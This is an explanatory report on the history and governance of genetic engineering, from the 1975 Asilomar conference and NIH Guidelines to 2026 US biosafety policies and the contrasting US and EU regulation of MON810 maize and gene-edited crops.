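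A field's small size was not enough to make scientists hold back. Nuclear physics was also a small field in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris published anyway, and the attempt broke down that spring. The biologists asked for less, since scientists could go on publishing and cloning most kinds of DNA, and they knew that a meeting within months would reconsider the pause. A scientist who waited might lose half a year, but had some confidence that competitors were waiting too.

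Fear of legislation also mattered. Participants and critics both said scientists worried that if they did not set limits themselves, politicians would do it less expertly. The fear of lawsuits came too late to explain the pause, because Dworkin spoke on the last evening of the meeting, but it helps explain why the meeting agreed on rules. Pressure from funders also came too late to explain the pause. The NIH later enforced its Guidelines through research grants, but nobody had threatened to withdraw a grant from a scientist who ignored the 1974 letter.

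There was little commercial competition. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first company built on the technique, until 1976. Rees thinks stronger competition and commercial pressure would make such an agreement harder to reach today. With only one successful case, nobody can say which of these conditions a pause needs.

### Weapons, ethics and the public

At the opening session, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. Critics have objected to this ever since. Yi summarises their view that the organisers treated a social question as a technical one and left out most of the people the technology would affect.

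Berg replied that the participants had no control over germ warfare and needed to concentrate on the immediate problem. He and Baltimore believe the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They argue that a later attempt to use the same approach for stem cell research failed because that dispute was about values rather than facts.

Berg's reply is persuasive on weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its weapons programme at the time. A meeting of biologists could hardly have prevented that expansion, although one of the Asilomar working groups called for a treaty to ban military uses of the new technique.

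The reply is weaker on who should have attended. The organisers invited few specialists in public health or ecology, yet they admitted in their own statement that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive in the wild. More such specialists would have improved the technical discussion, whether or not the public had a right to take part. Berg has argued that the many journalists present stopped the meeting from looking like a secret gathering. The journalists could report what they saw, but they attended as observers rather than as representatives of the public, and the organisers asked the Academy not to let anyone copy the tapes of the discussions.

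The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants thought mainly about experiments they wanted to do themselves and neglected commercial uses. Those uses were already close, and in November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods. Berg knew about the plans. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control the technique and keep its use safe, but Yi finds little evidence that anyone regulated it effectively in the commercial race that followed.

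Cohen and Boyer, by contrast, thought the meeting was too hostile to research. Cohen said that people who disagreed with the organisers were afraid to speak, and he compared the mood to a witch hunt. Participants voted by show of hands, so anyone who felt intimidated could not dissent in private. The organisers also revised the statement after the vote, and some participants disliked the changes.

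Defenders point to the public trust scientists gained by drawing attention to risks in their own work, and argue that experts could relax their own rules more quickly than a legislature could amend a law. Both advantages depend on experts judging their own research fairly. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the debate, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

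## How the laboratory rules were enforced, copied and relaxed

The scientists at Asilomar could only recommend safeguards. The NIH could require them, because much of American molecular biology depended on its grants. Its new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference ended and spent more than a year turning the conference statement into the Guidelines of June 1976.

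### Grants and local committees

Under the 1976 Guidelines, the scientist in charge of a project estimated the hazard and proposed containment levels. A committee at the university checked that the laboratory and staff training were adequate, and certified this to the NIH. NIH reviewers then examined the proposed containment before the agency released any money. The advisory committee dealt with new bacterial strains, doubtful cases and changes to the rules, and the NIH's director made the final decisions.

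A revision in December 1978 gave the local bodies, now called institutional biosafety committees, more power to approve experiments. At least a fifth of each committee's members, and no fewer than two, had to come from outside the institution. The government also added more non-scientists to the national committee. These changes partly addressed the complaint that biologists were judging their own work, although most local committee members were still colleagues of the applicants.

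The local committees still exist, but they need NIH's approval before they lower the containment level of any project, according to the agency's comparison of current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026). Their institutions must report serious accidents and violations within 30 days, and the more dangerous exposures immediately.

The NIH had no inspectors like the IAEA's, so it relied on institutions to report their own failures. In early 1977 members of the San Francisco team that cloned the rat insulin gene used a plasmid the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the resulting bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The breach became widely known only when *Science* reported it that September, and nobody lost a grant over it.

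In 1980, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat one patient in Israel and another in Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. The NIH found that he had broken its Guidelines and its rules on human subjects. He lost some of his federal funding and resigned as head of his division. His case made the threat of losing funding credible, but the penalty worked because he had federal grants.

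### Companies outside the system

Companies that funded their own research had no such reason to obey. The American drug industry's trade association said its members would broadly follow the Guidelines, but it objected to disclosing commercial plans and to the 10-litre limit on bacterial cultures, which made manufacturing impossible. In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary scheme to review companies' projects while protecting their trade secrets. Eli Lilly, which was preparing to sell human insulin, asked the committee for permission to grow larger cultures.

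Companies had other reasons to comply. They would need government approval to sell a drug, an accident could lead to lawsuits, and an open refusal might have persuaded Congress to pass a law. Grace concludes that those outside the NIH's authority followed the Guidelines voluntarily, though no inspectors checked compliance, as with the 1974 pause.

The rules also influenced how companies worked. Genentech and its academic partners made the human insulin gene chemically, which let them use lighter containment because a synthetic gene could not carry a hidden virus. A rival Harvard team wanted to clone the gene from human tissue, which required a P4 laboratory, the strictest grade. In September 1978 the team borrowed one at Porton Down, a British military research centre. After weeks of work it discovered that it had cloned rat insulin again, and Genentech had already announced its success.

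### Similar rules without a treaty

Britain had started work on its own rules before Asilomar. In 1976 an official working party recommended four grades of physical containment, and the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) to advise on individual experiments. Its members included scientists, representatives of industry and the public, and trade unionists, who spoke for the laboratory workers most likely to be exposed. In 1978 Britain made it a legal requirement to notify GMAG and the workplace safety regulator of such experiments. Unlike the American rules, this requirement also covered private companies.

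British officials relied more on physical barriers than the Americans did, and less on weakened bacteria. From 1979 GMAG also tried a scheme by Sydney Brenner, one of the Asilomar organisers, which replaced lists of experiments with a rough calculation:

risk = access × expression × damage

Access was the chance that the organism would get into a person and survive there, expression was the chance that the foreign gene would make its product, and damage was the chance that the product would cause harm. The three were multiplied, so an experiment that scored, for example, one in a million for access and one in a thousand for each of the others would have a combined score of one in a trillion. The inputs were guesses, often to the nearest factor of a thousand. But the formula showed which guess mattered, and a single new measurement could justify a change in containment.

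Scientific bodies spread these rules across Europe. The European Molecular Biology Organization set up an advisory committee, and the European Science Foundation, an association of national research funders, recommended the British approach to its members. Other countries borrowed from the British or American rules, and by the end of the 1970s most countries that did much recombinant DNA research had a national committee and graded containment rules.

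No treaty required any of this. The scientists had met at Asilomar, used the same strains of bacteria and wanted to exchange material and publish in the same journals. A country risked alarming its public if its rules were much looser than those elsewhere, and losing its researchers if they were much stricter. Vermeer says shared norms and like-minded expert communities are important to successful technology governance, and in this case the experts also sat on the committees that wrote the rules.

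In 1978 the European Commission tried to make the rules binding by proposing a directive that would have required national authorities to approve experiments in advance. By 1982, when fears had eased, European governments had settled for a non-binding recommendation that laboratories notify the authorities of their work.

In 1986 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, issued recommendations to its members on the safety of recombinant DNA. Its experts found no scientific basis for laws aimed specifically at the technique. For factories they recommended a basic standard called Good Industrial Large-Scale Practice, which applied to organisms with a long record of safe use or built-in limits on their survival, and they advised judging releases into the environment case by case. The European Community nevertheless passed a directive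 in 1990 specifically for genetically modified microbes in laboratories and factories. It legally required universities and companies to contain them. The United States never passed an equivalent law.

### Cambridge and the bills in Congress

An American law had looked likely for a time. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest grade, in an old building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald and Ruth Hubbard. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings in June and July, where scientists argued both sides in a packed council chamber. The council then asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt P3 and P4 work for three months, and later extended the pause.

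Cambridge appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. They heard experts from both sides for several months, including in a mock trial, and reported in January 1977. They unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some additions, such as health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city biohazards committee. In February the council put these rules into an ordinance and banned P4 work. The ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including private companies, which had no such legal duty under federal policy.

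The board's work is good evidence that lay people will not simply ban what frightens them. Despite the rules, the biotechnology company Biogen opened laboratories in Cambridge a few years later, and the city became one of the industry's main centres.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to license and inspect laboratories, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted to leave control with the health department. Both proposals would have extended federal rules to private companies. University scientists, who had feared legislation since before Asilomar, lobbied hard against the strictest versions. They particularly wanted a federal law to override local ones such as the Cambridge ordinance, but Kennedy opposed this. He withdrew support for his own bill in late 1977, and none of the others passed.

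New scientific claims contributed to this. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of gene cloning, reported in 1977 that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own inside living cells. Opponents of the bills cited this as proof that what Congress wanted to regulate already happened in nature. Critics replied that Cohen had created unusual laboratory conditions to make it happen.

### Testing the danger

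In June 1977 about 50 scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether *E. coli* K12, the standard laboratory strain, could become dangerous. Volunteers had swallowed K12 in earlier studies, and it had disappeared from their intestines within days. Gut bacteria need several traits together to cause disease, such as the ability to stick to the intestinal wall, and K12 lacks many of them. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told the NIH that participants agreed unanimously that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen.

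This did not mean that the research was safe, because a strain that could not cause an epidemic might still infect a laboratory worker or pass its plasmid to a hardier bacterium. Some participants complained that Gorbach had played down these possibilities in the letter.

Biologists also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain long interruptions. Animal cells remove these when they use the gene to make a protein, but bacteria cannot, so a random piece of mouse or human DNA was less likely than people had feared to produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

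Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, organised a direct test of the fear that had stopped Berg's experiment. They used polyoma, a tumour virus that infects mice even in tiny doses. In a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the team put the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and the plasmids into weakened K12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They then tested the animals' blood for antibodies, which would reveal an infection even in mice that looked healthy.

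None of the mice given bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA became infected. Viral DNA cut out of the plasmid and injected did infect mice, so cloning had not damaged it. The researchers also joined two copies of the viral DNA end to end, an arrangement from which an animal cell can reassemble a complete virus. Some of these preparations infected mice when injected, though much less readily than the virus itself.

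*Science* published the results in March 1979. Supporters of looser rules concluded that cloning made a tumour virus far less dangerous. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* later that year that the experiments had not covered all the risks. Their objection was fair, because the team had tested one virus in one kind of bacterium and had learned little about bacteria that make a toxin or a hormone.

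### Evidence or pressure

The December 1978 revision exempted several classes of experiment and lowered containment for many others. In January 1980 the NIH moved most work with K12 to the lowest levels, P1 and EK1, and in 1981 it exempted most of that work. Cloning a rat gene in K12 had required a restricted laboratory and special bacteria, but within about four years it could be done on an ordinary bench. Grace found that by 2015 the Guidelines put few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

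The order of events gives some support to the view that the NIH was learning from evidence. It began to draft looser rules after the Falmouth meeting, and the biggest exemptions went to K12, the strain scientists had studied most. Few companies were yet in a position to demand looser rules. But the first major revision came out before the polyoma results, so those results can help explain only the later changes.

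The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that pressure mattered more. In her account, leading scientists turned a limited finding about epidemics into a general assurance of safety, while governments worried about losing a new industry to foreign competitors. Britain's relaxation of its rules gave American scientists an argument for relaxing theirs, and American changes had a similar effect in Europe. The NIH also relaxed rules for organisms other than K12, although it had less direct evidence about them.

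In 1981 the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee rejected the proposal in 1982 and chose a milder revision that kept the Guidelines compulsory for grant recipients.

The evidence justified most of the relaxation for K12, and pressure probably made it faster and broader. No documented outbreak has since come from a recombinant laboratory strain, which suggests that the relaxed rules were adequate for ordinary cloning. It doesn't show that the same committees would have tightened the rules against their colleagues' wishes. That would have been a better test of whether they could learn from evidence, but no result justified stricter rules. The early precautions also left laboratories physically safer. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church count this among Asilomar's most important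 results.

### Asilomar again, and mirror life

In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting. The organisers invited specialists in ethics, law and security as well as biologists, and put biological weapons on the agenda, which their predecessors had refused to do. Participants drafted a series of short appeals that people could sign, rather than voting on a single set of rules. Unlike the 1975 statement, none of these appeals had the backing of a funding agency.

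One of the subjects was mirror life. The amino acids and sugars in living things come almost entirely in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape both the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check and immune defences, which recognise molecules by their shape. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

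In this case, as with the 1974 letter, scientists called for restraint before anyone had been harmed. But they could not propose small trials with graded containment, as their predecessors had, because a single escape might be irreversible. Scientists disagree about whether to ban the work immediately, and no government had outlawed it by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

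### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States has instead refused to fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research. On 5 May 2025, one day before a stricter policy on dangerous pathogen research was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. It bars federal money for research that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms.

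Under the new policy, scientists must assess their own proposals. A committee at their institution reviews doubtful ones, followed by an independent federal panel. Scientists who discover that their work may have become dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy resembles the 1976 guidelines, except that the NIH then graded most experiments by risk, while the new policy forbids funding for a whole category.

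Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed the ban and the mirror-life footnote in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories would hamper the response to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, told reporters that the policy might be too loose or too strict. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

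In August the NIH proposed replacing the recombinant DNA Guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms, but drop modified plants. Compliance would still be a condition of funding, and the rules would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever paid for the project. Individual committee members could approve some low-risk experiments, and institutions would have to publish their accident reports.

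A separate policy of 5 November covers synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order by post or make on a benchtop machine. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The suppliers must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA, for dangerous sequences. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that someone could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them.

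Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American purchasing rules may lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to the American market, without any international negotiation. In the 1970s, scientists' shared professional standards did more than trade to spread laboratory rules abroad.

The rules differ most in whom they bind:

| Rule | Who must follow it | Main sanction |
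|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Institutions with NIH support for this research | Loss of grants |
| US gain-of-function policy, July 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion |
| US DNA screening policy, November 2026 | The same recipients, in stages until October 2027 | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion |
| US select agent rules | Anyone in the country who holds listed pathogens or toxins | Legal penalties |
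| European rules on contained use | Universities and companies, through national law | National penalties |
| OECD recommendations of 1986 | Nobody | None |
| Appeals from the 2025 Asilomar meeting | Nobody | None |

An American company that takes no federal money could try to build a mirror bacterium without violating the July policy. A university that receives federal funds only has to report privately funded work of this kind each year, but the government "strongly" encourages it to prevent such work. The White House conceded in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, deal with DNA screening, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into a law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is.

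## Why the United States and Europe regulate the same crop differently

The NIH Guidelines of 1976 banned the release of any recombinant organism into the environment. Farmers need to plant crops outdoors, so by the mid-1980s governments needed a way to permit releases. The United States regulated them under existing laws, while the European Community wrote a new one.

In the 1990s Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, developed MON810, a maize with a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The gene makes the plant produce Cry1Ab, a protein that kills certain caterpillars by damaging their gut. Organic farmers have long sprayed the same bacterium on their crops. The main target of MON810 was the European corn borer, whose caterpillars tunnel into maize stems, where sprays can't easily reach them.

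| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Monsanto applied to two agencies and consulted a third | Monsanto applied to France, which passed the case to the other members |
| Reason for review | DNA from a plant virus, and a protein that kills insects | Use of genetic modification |
| Decision | Officials at each agency | The European Commission, after a vote by national officials; France then issued the permit |
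| Duration | January to December 1996 | 1995 to August 1998 |
| Food label today | "Bioengineered" disclosure, compulsory since 2022 | "Genetically modified", except for accidental traces of up to 0.9 per cent of an ingredient |

### Three American agencies

Under the Coordinated Framework of 1986, three agencies reviewed MON810, each for a different issue. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes the framework as product-based in principle, but in practice the process used to make a crop also mattered.

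The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has authority over plant pests, organisms that injure or infect plants. Its rules cover an engineered plant if it contains genetic material from a pest. Monsanto had switched on the Bt gene with a short piece of DNA from the cauliflower mosaic virus. This piece cannot cause disease, but the virus is a plant pest, so Monsanto had to ask the USDA to release the maize from regulation. It submitted field trial results and a description of the inserted DNA. The USDA asked whether MON810 was more likely than ordinary maize to harm other plants, for example by becoming a weed or spreading disease. The agency took about two months to decide that MON810 was not, partly because it had already cleared a closely related maize in 1995.

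A company could avoid this review by choosing different DNA. In 2011 the USDA said it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass from the lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro, because the company had not used any plant-pest DNA to make it. The grass might still have become a troublesome weed, and under a purely product-based rule, regulators would have examined that risk wherever the DNA came from.

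The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those a plant makes for itself. In MON810 maize, it treated the Cry1Ab protein and the genetic material needed to make it as the pesticide, but not the plant itself. The evidence included tests of large oral doses in mice, of how fast the protein broke down in artificial stomach fluid, and of its effects on honeybees, ladybirds and other harmless species. The EPA registered MON810 in December 1996. It later required most growers in the main maize-growing states to plant at least a fifth of their maize without Bt genes. Ordinary insects survive in these refuges and mate with any resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance.

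The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the rest of the food. In May 1992 it published a policy of treating food from engineered plants like other food. The seller is legally responsible for the food's safety and needs advance approval only if it has added a substance that differs significantly from those already in food. Companies can consult the FDA voluntarily before they sell a new crop, and nearly all do. Monsanto submitted a comparison of the nutrients in MON810 and ordinary maize, and the consultation ended in September 1996.

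Documents from a later lawsuit showed that some FDA scientists had objected to drafts of the 1992 policy because they thought genetic engineering might cause unexpected changes in a plant. A federal judge upheld the policy in 2000. The FDA still uses voluntary consultation and reaffirmed it in 2024 for gene-edited plants, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Under the 1992 policy, a food needed a special label only if it differed materially from the ordinary version, and MON810 did not differ materially from ordinary corn. Congress overrode this in 2016 with a law that requires food companies to disclose bioengineered ingredients. The law addresses consumers who want to know how their food was made, rather than safety.

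### America's 2020 rules and their reversal

In 2020 the USDA tried to bring its rules closer to the product-based ideal. The new rules, called SECURE, exempted engineered plants that conventional breeding could have produced. For other plants, officials first screened the crop and its new trait for any plausible way it could become a pest. Reviews took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and gene-edited plants would escape oversight.

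A coalition of farm and environmental groups sued. National Law Review's *District Court Grants Summary Judgment in Part to Plaintiffs* reports that a federal court in California vacated SECURE on 2 December 2024. The USDA went back to its earlier rules and restored them to the official code in June 2025. It again regulates a modified plant if the plant contains DNA from a plant pest or is found likely to be a plant pest itself. A company also needs a new decision for each separate insertion of DNA (a "transformation event"), even if officials have already reviewed the same gene in the same crop.

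The USDA still uses the old procedure regularly. In March 2026 it deregulated MON 95275, a maize with two insecticidal proteins, because the crop was unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than unmodified maize, according to Mondaq's *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered For Insect Resistance*. In November the department asked for public comments on a similar petition from the seed company Pioneer (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). Officials had compared Pioneer's maize with the unmodified variety it came from, essentially the same test that MON810 passed thirty years earlier.

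The USDA wants to simplify its rules again. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that a draft rule reached the White House on 8 June. The rule would exempt plants the EPA already regulates and products the USDA has already reviewed and released. A new maize with a Bt gene would then normally need only the EPA's approval and the FDA's voluntary consultation.

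### One application, fifteen governments

In Europe, MON810 fell under Directive 90/220, a process-based law from 1990, solely because it was genetically modified. A company applied in one member state, and if that state supported the application, the others could object. If any did, the case went to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which had to put its proposed decision to a vote of national representatives.

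Monsanto applied through France in 1995 for approval of MON810. The dossier covered much the same topics as the American ones, including the inserted DNA, toxicity and effects on other species. France supported the application but other governments objected, so the European Commission consulted its scientific committee on plants. In February 1998 the committee found no reason to expect harm. The Commission approved MON810 in April, and France issued the permit in August.

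The European approval process for the genetically modified maize took about three years, compared with one in the United States, though European scientists had reached much the same view of the maize as American officials. Policy diverged much more after that, when European governments largely stopped approving genetically modified crops.

### The standstill and the national bans

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crop or food under its main approval procedures, although no law imposed this moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing products through the food chain. France had sponsored MON810 only a few years earlier. The Commission could have forced decisions through but chose not to.

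Directive 2001/18, which replaced the earlier directive in October 2002, met some of these demands. Applicants now had to assess indirect and delayed effects, such as changes in how farmers use herbicides, and monitor the crop after it went on sale. Permits lasted at most ten years. Two further laws in 2003 required labels even on refined products such as maize oil, which may contain no detectable trace of modified DNA. They also gave the scientific assessment of genetically modified food to the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The standstill ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a sweetcorn for import. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged the delays at the World Trade Organization.

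EU governments' votes on genetically modified crops have nearly always fallen short of the qualified majority usually needed to approve or reject them, leaving the Commission to decide. Since 2014, a qualified majority has meant 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed another insect-resistant maize, called 1507, and only five supported it. Because the opponents had too small a share of the votes to reject it, the law still required the Commission to approve it. The company had applied in 2001, but the Commission never approved the maize.

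Several governments also banned MON810 maize, starting with Austria in 1999. EU law allowed this only if new evidence pointed to a risk, and EFSA repeatedly found the evidence inadequate. France banned it in 2008, and its highest administrative court annulled French bans in 2011 and 2013. The bans were popular, but the government had to defend them on scientific grounds.

Directive 2015/412 removed most of that difficulty. Member states can now prohibit the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land-use planning, farm policy or economic effects, as long as those reasons do not contradict EFSA's assessment of the crop's environmental risks. At first, they could also ask the company to exclude their territory, and Monsanto did not object. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wallonia, opted out of growing MON810. Food and feed made from it can still be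 sold there.

Monsanto applied to renew the permit for MON810 in 2007, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2009. The Commission renewed the approval for food and feed in 2017. The renewal for cultivation was still pending in the mid-2020s, but farmers could keep planting MON810 under the old permit.

### Gene editing and the 2018 ruling

Both directives exempted plants bred by older kinds of mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to chemicals or radiation and select useful mutants. These techniques change DNA at random, often in thousands of places. Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can change a chosen sequence and leave no foreign DNA.

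Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, argued in court that crops made with newer methods should be regulated. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed, ruling that the exemption for mutagenesis did not cover techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. A plant with one deliberate change made by a newer technique therefore needed full approval. Older techniques stayed exempt, even when they made thousands of random changes, because breeders had used them safely for a long time.

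The ruling was hard to enforce because radiation, natural mutation and CRISPR can all produce the same DNA sequence, and no laboratory test can then show which of them did. Inspectors can usually detect MON810 because its inserted DNA does not occur in ordinary maize, but for an edited plant they may have to rely on what the breeder tells them.

### The regulation of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at a chosen location, or cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or another it can be crossed with. According to the European Commission, the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but do not apply until 17 July 2028. The Commission still has to write the detailed requirements, and edited plants remain under the existing law until the new rules apply.

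European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within these limits:

- a targeted change may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, or delete any number;
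- each protein-coding sequence may contain no more than three such changes;
- longer sequences may be inserted if they come unbroken from the breeders' gene pool and, in most cases, do not interrupt one of the plant's own genes;
- the whole plant may have up to 20 changes for each copy of its genome, which works out at 40 for maize, with two copies, and 120 for bread wheat, with six.

A breeder could delete 500 nucleotides from a gene and stay in category 1, but an invented sequence of 21 nucleotides would exceed the limit. The limits measure how closely a plant resembles the products of ordinary breeding, which is at best a rough guide to danger. Changing a single nucleotide can disable a gene, while a long deletion elsewhere may have no effect. The French food safety agency, Anses, said similar limits in an earlier draft lacked a sound scientific basis. EFSA replied in 2024 that plants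 within those limits posed no greater risk than conventionally bred ones.

Officials check whether a plant meets the criteria but do not assess its risks. EFSA, or a national authority if the breeder wants to run field trials first, has 30 working days to examine the request. Once approved, a category 1 plant is exempt from the law on genetically modified organisms. Its seed must carry the label "NGT-1", but food made from it needs no special label. Organic farmers may not use it, although accidental traces do not count as a breach.

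All other plants made with these techniques belong to category 2. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation, labelling and tracing, though some requirements are adapted to the plant. Governments can still ban their cultivation.

A plant cannot qualify for category 1 if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance, however small the genetic change. The Brussels Times reports that the Parliament asked for these exclusions. Its members also sought to restrict patents on the new plants, but Shaw (2026), in *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation*, notes that those proposals failed and that breeders must disclose their patents instead.

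Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through the Parliament, called it "a historic victory for Europe's farmers", according to WAM (2026). News reports described the law as a shift to regulating the final plant rather than the process. That is true of category 1, but the shift is only partial. Plants with genes from species they cannot be crossed with stay under the old law however safe they prove to be, so the rules for MON810 do not change. Even in category 1, an edited plant needs an official check and a seed label, while a conventionally bred plant with identical DNA needs neither.

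The treatment of herbicide tolerance is the clearest remaining inconsistency. Although the exclusion looks product-based because it depends on a trait, it still distinguishes plants by breeding method. Farmers in Europe already grow, without approval under this law, herbicide-tolerant sunflowers bred by older methods, but a gene-edited sunflower with the same mutation would belong to category 2. Yet according to the regulation itself, heavy herbicide use can produce resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique".

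### The safety evidence

The transatlantic difference does not appear to come from one side having better evidence of danger. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that food from the engineered crops then on sale was riskier than food from conventional ones. It also compared the United States and Canada with Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten much less engineered food, and found no differences in trends in cancer, obesity or allergies that it could attribute to such food.

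The comparison would miss a small effect, because diets and health care also differ between the two continents. Feeding trials give more direct evidence about MON810. In GRACE, an EU-funded project, researchers fed rats a diet containing up to a third MON810 maize for 90 days, and in one trial for a year. They found no harm. Angelika Hilbeck and other critics argued in *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (2015) that results like these do not support a general claim of safety, because each crop is different. The National Academies also rejected sweeping statements about engineered crops, whether favourable or not, but found the record of existing ones reassuring.

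The environmental evidence is less uniform. In 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that pollen from a Bt maize killed monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory. Field studies two years later found that pollen from MON810 had little effect at realistic doses, while pollen from another Bt maize, Event 176, was much more toxic. Both were products of genetic engineering, so a rule based on the technique alone would have applied equally to both.

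Some insects have also evolved resistance. By 2007 researchers in South Africa had reported a stem borer that could survive on MON810. The National Academies committee considered resistant insects and weeds a serious problem for farmers. But a 2018 meta-analysis of 21 years of field data, by Elisa Pellegrino and colleagues, found about 29 per cent less of certain fungal toxins in engineered maize. Fungi often enter maize through insect wounds, so fewer caterpillars means less contamination.

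None of this gives Europe a special reason to reject MON810. EFSA, which advises European governments, reached much the same conclusion about the crop's safety as the American agencies. The National Academies committee recommended basing regulation on how new a plant's traits are and how much harm they could do, a standard that neither side fully meets.

### Why Europe hesitated

Many accounts begin with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, but it can explain only what happened from 1996 onward, and the European Community had adopted its process-based law in 1990. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that the disease had probably spread to people. The first large shipments of engineered American soybeans reached Europe that autumn, when official assurances about food had little credibility. BSE also explains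 some countries' positions poorly. Britain had by far the most cases, yet its government generally supported genetically modified crops. Austria banned MON810 two years before it found its first infected cow.

The problem of trust went beyond BSE. In *Worlds Apart?* (1999), George Gaskell and colleagues compared opinion surveys and found that Americans had more confidence in their regulators than Europeans did, but not that Europeans knew less about the science. Attitudes could also change quickly. From 1996 British supermarkets sold a clearly labelled purée made from genetically modified tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well at first. The supermarkets withdrew it in 1999, after campaigners and newspapers had turned against such food.

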